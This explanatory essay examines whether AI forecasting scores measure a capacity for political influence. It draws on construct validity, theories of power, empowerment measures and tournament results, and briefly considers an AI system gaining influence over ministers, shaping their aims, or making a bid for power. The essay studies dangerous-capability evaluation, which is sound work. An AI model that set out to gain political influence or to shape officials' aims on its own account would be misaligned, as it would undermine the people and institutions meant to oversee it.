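# Whether forecasting accuracy measures an AI system's capacity for political influence

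## The claim and the steps it depends on

AI systems now forecast elections, wars and policy decisions about as well as skilled human forecasters. Some writers take this skill as a sign of how much political power such systems could gain, or of the limits on that power. Getting from a test score to either conclusion takes several steps that people seldom write out. Forecasting accuracy is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match outcomes over many questions. Political influence is causing others in politics to decide or act differently than they otherwise would have.

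To estimate the chance that the Dutch government will fall before the end of June, a good forecaster counts the votes in parliament, looks up how often similar governments collapse within half a year, checks when the budget is due, and settles on a number, say 15%. To make the government fall, someone has to get particular members of parliament to turn against it. That requires a way to reach them, something to offer them or threaten them with, and usually their respect. Forecasting skill helps, since a plotter who misjudges which members are wavering will waste effort on the wrong ones. But a person can forecast the fate of many governments accurately without changing a single vote, and a party boss can bring down one government despite having poor judgement about others.

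The blogger Scott Alexander encountered this gap between forecasting and influence in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). He asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One system estimated the probability at 1% and the other at 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that is devoting money and energy to getting such a treaty. He did not give up on it, and supposed instead that the question lay outside what these systems are good at. Even a campaigner who accepted both estimates would still not know which official to approach.

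The question matters for AI risk because one well-known scheme for identifying dangerous models already includes forecasting scores. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed capabilities that developers should test for. One is "political strategy", which covers the social modelling and planning an actor needs to gain and exercise political influence. Their example is a model that scores highly in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations. They cite no evidence that forecasting accuracy is connected to this capability. If it isn't, a developer could raise the alarm over a harmless model because it forecasts well, or clear a manipulative one because it forecasts badly.

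### Tournaments and language models

In a forecasting tournament, many entrants assign probabilities to the same questions. Each question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, so the organisers can later score the forecasts. They compare entrants with one another because even a perfect record on easy questions is weak evidence of skill. The ACE tournament, which a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored in the 2010s, drew more than 9,000 participants and used 600 questions, according to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). People with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in such tournaments are called superforecasters. In the Metaculus Cup, which the forecasting website Metaculus runs, people and AI systems compete each season on about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal or whether the United States will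 attack Iran.

Most of the AI entrants are language models. A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then further trained to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers who want good forecasts usually add a scaffold, which is software that makes the model search, split up a question and combine several answers. Alexander asked one such system, from the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes and $8 to return a probability of 7%, with 212 sources.

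### Four versions of the claim

"Forecasting skill shows how much political influence an AI system could have" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

The strongest reading of the claim is that ranking AI systems by forecasting accuracy also ranks them by their capacity for political influence. A system's capacity is the influence it could have in a specified setting with specified resources, whether or not it uses that capacity.

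On a much weaker reading, forecasting is one component of influence, so an actor who forecasts better can exert more influence, other things equal. This is plausible, but it doesn't make forecasting accuracy a good measure of influence. Literacy is also a component of political influence, yet a reading test would be a poor measure of a politician's power. Shevlane and colleagues come closest to this reading. Their entry covers both social modelling and planning, and a forecasting score bears mainly on social modelling.

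Other writers argue that if AI cannot forecast politics much better than people can, it cannot gain much more influence than people can either. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They do not derive the limit on persuasion from the limit on forecasting. They attribute both to a large element of chance, which leaves human performance already close to the best possible. Alexander, not Narayanan and Kapoor, treats forecasting as the test case for the rest. The argument from limited forecasting to limited influence also assumes that a highly influential system must be an excellent forecaster, which would not follow even if every excellent forecaster were influential. A system with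 ordinary foresight might gain influence by holding a million conversations at once, and anyone making the argument has to rule out such alternatives.

In the last version, a forecasting score indicates general ability, meaning whatever makes a model do better on many different tests at once, and general ability brings influence. There is some support among people for a link between general ability and forecasting accuracy. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* lists general intelligence, along with political knowledge and open-minded thinking, among the traits that predict accuracy. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) raises the possibility of the reverse effect, that work on better forecasting improves a system's general capabilities, or at least its "raw power". Because this version gives forecasting no special role, a score in mathematics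 or programming might serve just as well, and anyone who holds it needs to explain what forecasting adds.

### What it takes to validate a test

Whether a score supports any of these claims depends on construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the thing named. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) developed the idea for attributes that can't be measured directly, such as anxiety. It gives the example of a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. A psychologist who uses X only to predict sweating needs no evidence beyond that correlation. If she claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, she also needs evidence against other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. She could check whether X scores correlate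 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, which would support the anxiety interpretation, and whether they are unrelated to social class and career aims, which would count against the ambition interpretation.

Cronbach and Meehl also discuss a similar case. Psychologists had measured "empathy" by having a judge observe a person briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on several habits the judge applied to everyone, so they could not count as evidence of skill at reading particular people. For instance, a judge who always guesses the typical answer can do well without noticing anything about the person. Similarly, a political forecaster can rely on the fact that governments rarely fall in any given month. The forecaster is right to use that fact and will often be accurate, but may still have no idea what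 would make a particular parliament change its mind.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), describes two general ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out important parts of what it is supposed to measure, or it can pick up something extra, as when a history exam penalises slow readers. A forecasting tournament used as a test of political influence can be criticised on both counts. It leaves out bargaining, making promises and being believed, and it rewards fast searching and careful reading of the rules for resolving questions, skills that have little to do with power over other people.

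AI researchers have often skipped this kind of checking. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats construct validity as essential for benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, when they target an abstract ability such as reasoning. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they tested, or no definition, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. A benchmark's name can also mislead. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that models' rankings on one test of social bias were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. When GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this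 revealed remarkably little about its ability to practise law, because the exam emphasises recalled knowledge over skills that are hard to test.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", not the test itself. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this idea into a procedure in which one writes down the argument from the score to the conclusion, including every inference and assumption, and then asks how plausible each one is. Bolder conclusions need more support. Kane adds that rejecting one use of a score need not discredit a more modest interpretation underlying it, so a forecasting score could fail completely as a sign of influence and still be a good measure of forecasting.

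### The inference in four premises

Written out in Kane's way, the argument from forecasting to influence runs as follows.

1. A system's score in forecasting tournaments reflects skill at foreseeing politics.
2. That skill extends to foreseeing the effects of the system's own actions.
3. A system that foresees the effects of its actions can persuade people and outmanoeuvre them.
4. The resulting gain in influence is large compared with what money, office, access and legitimacy provide.

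Therefore a system with a high forecasting score has a large capacity for political influence.

The component version doesn't need the premise about size, and the general-ability version skips the middle steps of the argument. The argument for the full conclusion needs all four premises. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance, supposing the earlier ones true, would give all four together a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. This is the chance that the argument works, and its conclusion might still be true for some other reason. The premises also need separate tests, because finding that an accurate forecaster had no influence would not by itself show which premise was wrong. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, "any link in the chain may be wrong".

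Forecasting scores support the premise that an AI system can foresee politics if they hold up on new questions, across countries and kinds of event, and if the outcomes could not have been in the model's training text. A lead that disappears when the system can't see betting prices and other people's forecasts would count against the premise, because copying a good estimate takes no understanding of politics. So would a lead that comes entirely from questions about share prices. Alexander points out that tournaments test forecasters heavily on questions like who will win the next election, and yield far less data on slow, society-wide or very strange events. A bid for power by an AI system would presumably be a strange event.

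*Foreseeing one's own effects.* Tournament questions normally ask for passive prediction, which means estimating what will happen without choosing any action. Deciding what to do requires interventional prediction, which means estimating what would happen if a particular action were taken. Suppose governments that sack their finance minister tend to fall soon afterwards, because governments already in trouble sack ministers. A forecaster who knows this pattern will raise the probability of a collapse on hearing of a sacking, and will score well for it. But a prime minister who keeps a hated finance minister because of the same pattern may be making things worse. Good evidence for this premise would be a trial in which a system predicts the result of each of several actions, someone then picks one at random, and over many rounds the system gets the differences between the actions right. If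 the system predicted events accurately but showed no skill at predicting those differences, that would be evidence against the premise. This kind of evidence is harder to get than a tournament score, because only one action is taken in each case and nobody sees what the others would have done.

*Persuading and outmanoeuvring.* Foresight helps only if some available action would have the desired effect. A system might correctly predict that nothing it could write to a member of parliament would change her vote. Other people also respond. A prime minister who learns that someone is lobbying undecided members may lobby them too. Experiments can test whether better forecasters are more persuasive by comparing how much their messages change people's attitudes or behaviour on average, relative to a control group. Negotiations and strategy games can show whether better predictions of the other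 players lead to better results. Both kinds of study have to hold general ability fixed, because a more capable model may be better at forecasting and also at persuasion or negotiation without the forecasting being the cause.

Cronbach and Meehl suggest checking a test of intellectual functioning by seeing whether coaching that raises a pupil's score also improves the pupil's schoolwork. If only the score rises, the test is a poor measure. A scaffold is a sort of coaching. If adding one improved a model's forecasts but not its negotiating, even though the model could use those forecasts while it negotiated, that would count against reading the forecasting score as a sign of influence.

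*The size of the gain.* This premise would gain support if actors with similar resources but different foresight ended up with very different amounts of influence. It would be doubtful if resources explained nearly all the variation. Alexander gives one reason for doubt: many policies go ahead although no honest expert supports them, so it is unclear why one more opposing expert, even an AI, should change anything. However, an AI system need not own the resources itself. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks, and some governments already take advice from forecasters, as the British government does through its Cosmic Bazaar platform. A system that advises a minister already has access that a high tournament score would not give it. The influence it gains from accuracy may therefore differ from what a system acting alone would gain from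 the same accuracy, and a study has to specify which case it is testing before its result can bear on this premise.

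## What political influence is

Political scientists who write about power usually begin with Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), which defines A's power over B as the extent to which A can make B do what B would not otherwise do. In Dahl's example, a policeman who sends traffic down a side road has power over the drivers, but a bystander who commands them to keep to the right does not, because they would do so anyway. Dahl uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably. Some later writers reserve "influence" for cases without threats, but the argument from forecasting to influence concerns the broad sense, which includes threats and bribes as well as advice.

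Dahl turns the definition into a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does x if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does x if A does not. The amount of A's power is

M = p₁ − p₂

If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes when the President appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance when he doesn't, then the appeal has an M of 0.3, the difference between the two. Dahl's student Jones has a 0.01 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl doesn't change that, so M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 0.99 and M rises to 0.98.

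M, Dahl's measure of the amount of power, means little unless we specify who is influencing whom, about what, and by what means. Dahl can get ten students to turn up for a Friday exam, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying. He thinks we can't say who has more power unless we are willing to treat the two cases as comparable. Changing the minds of 49 undergraduates is also not equivalent to changing the minds of 49 senators. Nobody can check a claim that an AI system has "a large capacity for political influence" without knowing whom it would influence, about what, and by what means.

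Dahl also recognized that accurate forecasting can be mistaken for influence. With two colleagues, he ranked 34 US senators by how much the Senate's decisions varied with each senator's vote. Nobody had recorded what the senators did before the votes, so the three researchers took each vote as a sign of which side the senator had worked for. This method fails for what Dahl called a "chameleon", a senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. If he guesses perfectly, he will rank first even though he has influenced no one. Observing what senators do before the roll call would solve the problem, but Dahl expected such observations to be scarce. Similarly, if an AI adviser's recommendations always match what the government then does, the adviser may be influencing the government or only predicting its decisions well.

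Some people often get the outcomes they want without predicting them or trying to bring them about. *Power and Luck*, by Lukes and Haglund, discusses the suggestion that these people are lucky, and that luck is not power.

### Agendas and preferences

In *Who Governs?*, his 1961 book on New Haven, Dahl judged influence largely by counting who got proposals adopted and who blocked other people's. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this leaves out the power to keep a proposal from coming up at all. For example, a factory owner can get their way without a vote by keeping the council from ever discussing air pollution. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), added that the powerful may also shape what people want, so that nobody has a grievance to raise.

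Political scientists often take these objections to refute Dahl's concept of power. David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that they apply only to one of the ways Dahl counted influence in New Haven, and reports that Lukes later accepted that the 1957 concept covers both agenda control and the shaping of preferences. Calculating M for a case of agenda control supports Baldwin's argument. Suppose the council has a 0.6 chance of leaving pollution off its agenda if the owner speaks to the chairman, and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't. The owner's M over the council's silence is 0.5, but a researcher who reads only the voting record would miss this influence. A forecasting record has a similar gap, because question writers can only ask about bills that somebody has thought of.

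p₂ is even harder to estimate for preferences, because it is then the chance that people would have wanted something if nobody had tried to influence them. Lukes discusses steelworkers in Gary, Indiana, who put up with poisonous air. Baldwin replies that they may have been weighing the air against their jobs, and an observer can't tell from their silence alone whether they were doing that or someone had influenced what they wanted.

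The 1957 formula does not cover one kind of power. Suppose the council drops its pollution plan because it expects the owner to close the factory, though the owner has done and said nothing. The formula compares what happens when A acts with what happens when A doesn't, and here A, the owner, never acts. Dahl changed his definition in 1976, basing it on what A prefers, partly to deal with these "anticipated reactions". The council does the forecasting in this case, and the owner may not know that the plan ever existed.

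### Capacity, use and resources

In the 2005 edition of his book, Lukes corrected his earlier account of power, describing it as a capacity that its holder may never need to use. For example, a president who always succeeds by threatening a veto will have no vetoes on record. A log of an AI system's past actions is therefore not enough to determine its capacity for influence.

Gaining power also differs from exercising it. A politician has to judge when the incumbent is weak to win a party leadership, and has to hold a coalition together to pass a budget a year later. Foresight might decide one of these contests and matter little in the other, so a study of who reaches office can't show how much foresight helps in exercising power.

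Skill is different from resources. Dahl calls an actor's resources the base of its power. A president's base includes jobs to hand out, the veto and a following among voters. Other actors have money, armed force, allies or legitimacy, which is other people's belief that they have a right to be obeyed. A base has no effect until someone uses it, for instance by making a promise or a threat, and that takes skill. Morriss named the reduction of power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Keith Dowding argues that whether it is a fallacy depends on how one measures the resources.

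A party's influence in a parliament can look very different depending on how it is measured. Suppose three parties hold 50, 49 and 1 of 100 seats, and a motion needs 51 votes. The largest party can win with either or both of the others, but the two smaller parties together fall one vote short. The Banzhaf index counts how often each party is critical, meaning that a winning group would lose without it.

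| Winning group | Votes | Critical parties |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | only the party with 50 |

The largest party is critical three times and the others once each, which gives shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The party with one seat therefore has as much voting power as the party with 49. Dahl's subtraction also gives these two parties equal power. If the other two parties vote by tossing coins, a motion passes half the time when the one-seat party supports it and a quarter of the time when it opposes it, a difference of 0.25. The difference is also 0.25 for the party with 49 seats, and 0.75 for the largest.

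Nobody in this example predicted anything. If one seat passes from the 49-seat party to the largest, the largest can carry every motion alone, and the other two have no voting power however well they forecast. The coin tosses are artificial. If the two big parties always vote together, the one-seat party never decides anything. If they often split, predicting the next split could help its leader get more in return for her vote, but the rules and the seat counts give that vote its value.

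The index measures power over outcomes, and Dahl's formula can also measure power over particular people. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) shows that these can differ, using the example of three people who have equal chances of deciding an outcome and no way to influence one another. An index by Shapley and Shubik, which resembles Banzhaf's, gives each person a third of the power, while Dahl's measure gives each zero power over the others. Conversely, an AI system might change the votes of twenty members of parliament on a bill without changing whether it passes.

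### Foresight and control in bits

Information theory, the mathematics of signals, distinguishes foresight from control more precisely. It uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

*Predictive Information* (Bialek and Tishby, 1999) defines predictive information as the information that past observations provide about the future. If two parties alternate in government every year without fail, someone who has no idea which will govern next year can find out by looking up which governs now, and so gains one bit of information.

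For control, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treat an agent's actions as a message that it sends into its surroundings. They ask how much of the message the agent could read back from its own sensors some steps later. Empowerment is the largest amount possible, over all the ways the agent might choose its actions:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S is the later sensor reading, I is the mutual information between them, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence. Empowerment is zero if the actions change nothing the agent can sense. At the other extreme, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), an agent that can bring about any of N distinguishable states at will has log₂ N bits of empowerment, or three bits for eight states. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) explains that empowerment,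 too, measures capacity rather than use.

Either quantity can be high while the other is zero. The observer of the alternating governments has one bit of predictive information but no empowerment, because the observer cannot affect who governs. Suppose a clerk draws lots each morning to choose which of eight messages to put on a signboard. She has three bits of empowerment over the board because she controls it completely, but its predictive information is zero because yesterday's message does not help predict today's.

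These extreme cases show only that the definitions are independent. In practice, knowledge can add to control. Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent may gain empowerment by knowing the state of its surroundings. For example, a lobbyist might have two arguments for a bill, one about jobs and one about national pride. Half of all ministers say yes to the jobs argument and no to the pride argument, and the other half do the reverse. If she can't tell which kind of minister she is facing, she gets a yes half the time whatever she says, so her choice of argument carries zero bits. Knowing the kind of minister lets her get whichever answer she wants, which is one bit. That gain comes from predicting how each minister will respond to each argument. A forecaster who gives every such meeting a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing that would help her choose between the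 arguments.

*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports a related result: in computer models with several agents, an agent loses empowerment when it deals with another whose behaviour it can't predict accurately, and an agent that only maximises its own empowerment will avoid the others. An agent needs less foresight, though, if it can watch what happens and adjust. A minister who can announce a proposal and withdraw it the next day doesn't have to predict the reaction. Klyubin and colleagues' agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance, whereas *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which a person observes what happens and responds.

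Empowerment would still be a poor measure of political influence. It does not distinguish control over people from control over objects such as furniture. It also leaves out effects that the agent never perceives, so an agent that brought down a government without learning of it would get no credit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several interacting agents, and politics normally involves several.

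### The unbelieved forecaster and the shortsighted veto-holder

Accurate forecasting is not enough for political influence. Suppose someone forecasts every political event perfectly and nobody believes her. Her predictive information is as high as it can be, but her warnings change nothing, so p₁ equals p₂ and M is zero for any decision she warns about.

The thought experiment requires that people ignore her rather than do the opposite of what she advises, since a predictable opposite reaction could give her power. Dahl allows for such negative power, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the son reliably goes swimming instead. Riker observes that anyone who knows about such a reaction can exploit it by asking for the opposite of what he wants. She must also have no other means of influence, such as betting on her forecasts and using the winnings to fund a political party. It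 is odd that nobody believes her, since a perfect record is a good reason to believe someone. The thought experiment does not show how often accuracy wins trust, or how much trust it wins.

A prediction can influence a decision if people believe it, even if it is inaccurate. If a minister abandons a bill because a trusted adviser puts its chances at 5%, the adviser has changed the decision whether the true chance was 5% or 60%. Researchers call the ability to change people's behaviour through predictions performative power.

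Suppose a president forecasts badly but holds a veto that nobody can override. A popular bill has a 0.1 chance of failing if he leaves it alone and is certain to fail if he vetoes it, so his M over its failure is 0.9. Influence therefore doesn't require good forecasting. He may use the veto to kill a bill that would have saved his own party at the next election, but that mistake doesn't reduce M, because Dahl defines it without reference to what the actor intends. Baldwin makes a similar point against Lukes, who held that power must benefit whoever has it, and his counterexamples include Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Poor foresight does give the president less control over whether his influence benefits him. Gaining the veto is a separate matter, and may have taken excellent judgement.

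The actors in both cases have unequal resources, so neither case rules out that foresight raises influence among actors with equal resources. Suppose two lobbyists each have time to call ten members of a parliament of 100. Ten members are wavering, and a call wins over a wavering member three times in ten and never wins over anyone else. The first lobbyist knows which members are wavering and gains three votes on average. The second picks names at random, reaches one wavering member on average, and gains 0.3 votes, a tenth as many. But a third lobbyist with no foresight and enough staff to call all 100 members also gains three votes on average. Evidence is needed to determine how far foresight and resources can replace each other in real politics, and how much of one it takes to replace the other.

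### Whose influence it is

Dahl describes a company whose president announces new policies and gets immediate compliance from the top officials, but the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to him first. To work out who influenced whom, Dahl looks at the order of events, because A's attempt to influence B has to come before B's response. The order of events also helps when an AI system advises a minister. If the minister had settled on the policy before asking the system for arguments to support it, the system's power over his choice, which Dahl calls M, is close to zero.

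If the advice did come first, both the system and the minister may have influence. Suppose a bill has a 0.8 chance of passing if the minister backs it and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't. Suppose also that he backs it with probability 0.7 if the system recommends it and 0.2 if the system advises against it. The minister's M over the bill is then 0.7, and the system's M over the minister is 0.5. If the system affects the bill only through him, the bill passes with probability 0.59 after a favourable recommendation (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) and 0.24 after an unfavourable one (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), so the system's M over the bill is 0.35. Unlike the Banzhaf shares, these figures do not divide up a fixed total, so the system's influence does not reduce the minister's.

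Whether the 0.35 counts as the system's own influence depends partly on the definition of influence. Dahl limited his measure to people, groups, offices and governments, so applying it to software extends it. He did not require intent, but Baldwin thinks that "getting" someone to do something implies a purpose. Without that requirement, a rain forecast that keeps voters at home also has influence, though this does not mean the weather service controls the government. For judging the danger of an AI system, the definition matters less than whose aims the results follow.

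An experimenter could test whether a policy's direction comes from the minister or the AI system by changing one at a time. The experimenter would first give the same system to two ministers with opposite aims. If one gets the lower taxes he wanted and the other gets the higher taxes he wanted, the direction comes from the ministers, and the system has added to their influence. The experimenter would then give one minister several systems that forecast equally well. If his policies change with the system, some of the direction comes from the system or the company that trained it. The first comparison works only if the ministers' aims are their own. A minister who has consulted the same system every day for two years may have picked up some of his aims from it, which is Lukes's third kind of power. To find out, the experimenter would need to compare him with similar ministers who had never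 used the system.

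## What forecasting scores measure and how AI systems score

People who infer an AI system's capacity for political influence from its forecasting accuracy assume that a high tournament score reflects skill at predicting politics. Whether it does depends on how organisers score forecasts and what they ask about.

### The Brier score

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

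Even a forecaster who knows the right probability can't expect a score of zero. Suppose an event has a true probability p and the forecaster gives it q. With probability p the event happens, and the squared error is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the squared error is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for giving the wrong probability, and it is zero when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the forecast. If p is 0.7, that term is 0.21, so a forecaster who gives 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21, and one who gives 0.6 can expect 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22.

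Giving 0.6 when the true probability is 0.7 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01, a difference that luck can easily hide. Whenever the event doesn't happen, the forecaster who gave 0.6 gets the better score, 0.36 against 0.49. Over fifty independent questions like this, roughly a season of the Metaculus Cup, a forecaster who always gives 0.6 would still beat one who always gives 0.7 about 22% of the time. It takes about 340 such questions for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

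Nobody knows the true probability of an outcome in a real election or coalition crisis. If a forecaster gave a government a 70% chance of surviving and it collapsed, the forecaster may have misjudged the probability or been unlucky. Researchers disagree about how much of the best forecasters' error is avoidable.

### Calibration, discrimination and difficulty

Over many questions, a Brier score separates into parts that we can calculate without knowing p. Suppose 15 of 100 governments fall within six months. One forecaster gives every government a 15% chance of falling. She is perfectly calibrated, since events she gave 15% happened 15% of the time, but she doesn't distinguish unstable governments from stable ones. A second forecaster gives twenty governments 55% and the other eighty 5%. Eleven of the twenty fall, and four of the eighty. He is also perfectly calibrated, and he discriminates,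 meaning that on average he gives higher probabilities to the governments that do fall. A third forecaster picks out the same twenty governments, but his probabilities are too extreme, at 90% for those and 0% for the rest.

All three start from 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, the value that the uncertainty of the events alone would give. Miscalibration raises it and discrimination lowers it.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration adds | Discrimination subtracts | Brier score |
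|---|---|---|---|
| 15% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 |
| 55% or 5% | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0875 |
| 90% or 0% | 0.0265 | 0.0400 | 0.1140 |

Someone who wanted to bring down a government would learn as much from the third forecaster as from the second, because both identify the same twenty, and would learn nothing from the first. Yet the third forecaster's score is closer to the first's than to the second's. A forecaster can also improve a Brier score by correcting general overconfidence, without learning anything about any government. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that refitting bots' probabilities to their past record improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. For comparison, the best language model on a different test trailed superforecasters by 0.02 in October 2025.

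Scores also depend on which questions a forecaster answers. Someone who gives a 1% chance that a secure prime minister will resign this week will probably score close to zero, while someone who forecasts tight referendums will score near 0.25, even if they know far more about politics. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No. A forecaster who knew only that could give every question a 33% chance of Yes and expect a score of 0.22.

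Metaculus therefore ranks forecasters by peer scores, which compare each forecaster with the others on the same question, so that an easy question helps nobody. A score of zero is average for the field. This also means that identical forecasts earn more points against weaker opponents. With only two competitors, Metaculus calls the result a head-to-head score. For a bot team and a team of professionals, on a question that resolves Yes, it is

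100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 70%, the bots score −15.4 points when it happens. When it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities of No, 40% and 30%, and the bots score +28.8. If 70% is the true probability, the bots average −2.2. To average about −20, they would have to give the event about a 39% chance.

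Because the formula uses logarithms, it penalizes confident mistakes severely. A bot that gives 1% to an event that happens, where the professionals gave 50%, loses 391 points, enough to lower its average over 99 questions by almost four. Some of the difference between good and bad scores comes from avoiding such accidents. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions a bot that lost 80 points on one question because of a unit mix-up, and about 150 points by missing ten questions.

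### Inside an AI forecaster

The company Cassi AI built the system that led the ForecastBench leaderboard in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the steps the system follows. The question of whether the Dutch government will fall before the end of June can illustrate them.

The system first generates sub-questions and search queries. For the Dutch case, these might cover when parliament votes on the budget and whether any coalition party has threatened to leave. It then retrieves recent material and filters out anything irrelevant or outdated. Several language models each produce a forecast from what remains, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives a single probability.

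Metaculus runs much simpler bots as a baseline. Each one searches the news, puts the results into a single prompt of about thirty lines, and runs it five times. Metaculus instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No, and one that leads to Yes. It also reminds the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The bot then combines the five answers. If it took the median of 9%, 11%, 12%, 15% and 30%, the forecast would be 12%, and the outlying 30% would have little effect.

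Many developers correct the system's forecasts as a final step. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and their outcomes, then uses that curve to adjust new forecasts. If events forecast at 90% have happened only 80% of the time, the curve lowers a new 90% forecast towards 80%. Other developers limit the range of forecasts so that the system never gives a probability below, say, 2%.

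AI systems' forecasting accuracy depends heavily on search. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the AIA system's Brier score was 3.6 times worse without search in a live test. It also cites a survey in which the makers of prize-winning bots used a median of about 28 model calls per question, compared with about seven for the others. Elaborate systems have also begun to widen their lead over simple ones. At least one of Metaculus's own bots finished in the top ten of every FutureEval tournament before spring 2026, when the best came 18th of 173.

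### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

FutureEval, which Metaculus runs, is the cleanest comparison between AI systems and skilled people, because both answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had picked for their records, answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose ten bots to compare with the professionals based on their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot couldn't join the team by being lucky on the 99 questions used for the comparison.

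The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and computed the head-to-head scores below. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Round | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
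|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The gap changed little through four rounds and then nearly closed within a year. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large by chance 93.5% of the time. The improvement from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance.

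A statistical tie does not rule out a real difference. A bot team that gave 60% wherever the professionals correctly gave 70% would average −2.2, which is well within the spring interval. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Individual professionals also did better against the bots than their team did. Nine of the ten finished ahead of every bot in spring, and four of the ten did in summer.

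The spring scores by question type are harder to reconcile with the premise. The bots averaged −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions, but +3.47 on questions with a numerical answer. Questions about who wins an election or whether a government falls usually belong to the first two types. However, there were only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numerical ones, and Metaculus warns against relying on these figures.

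Some bot makers also once found a way to raise their scores on numerical questions without making their bots better forecasters. When the answer had to be a whole number, such as Airbus's deliveries in a month, they put all their probability on whole numbers and none in between. People couldn't easily do the same, because they entered forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage.

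In summer 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). AI systems took both of the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A few weeks before the end, AI systems were in first, fourth and fifth place and people were in second and third, according to a table from 20 August in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on political questions, but now thinks they are close.

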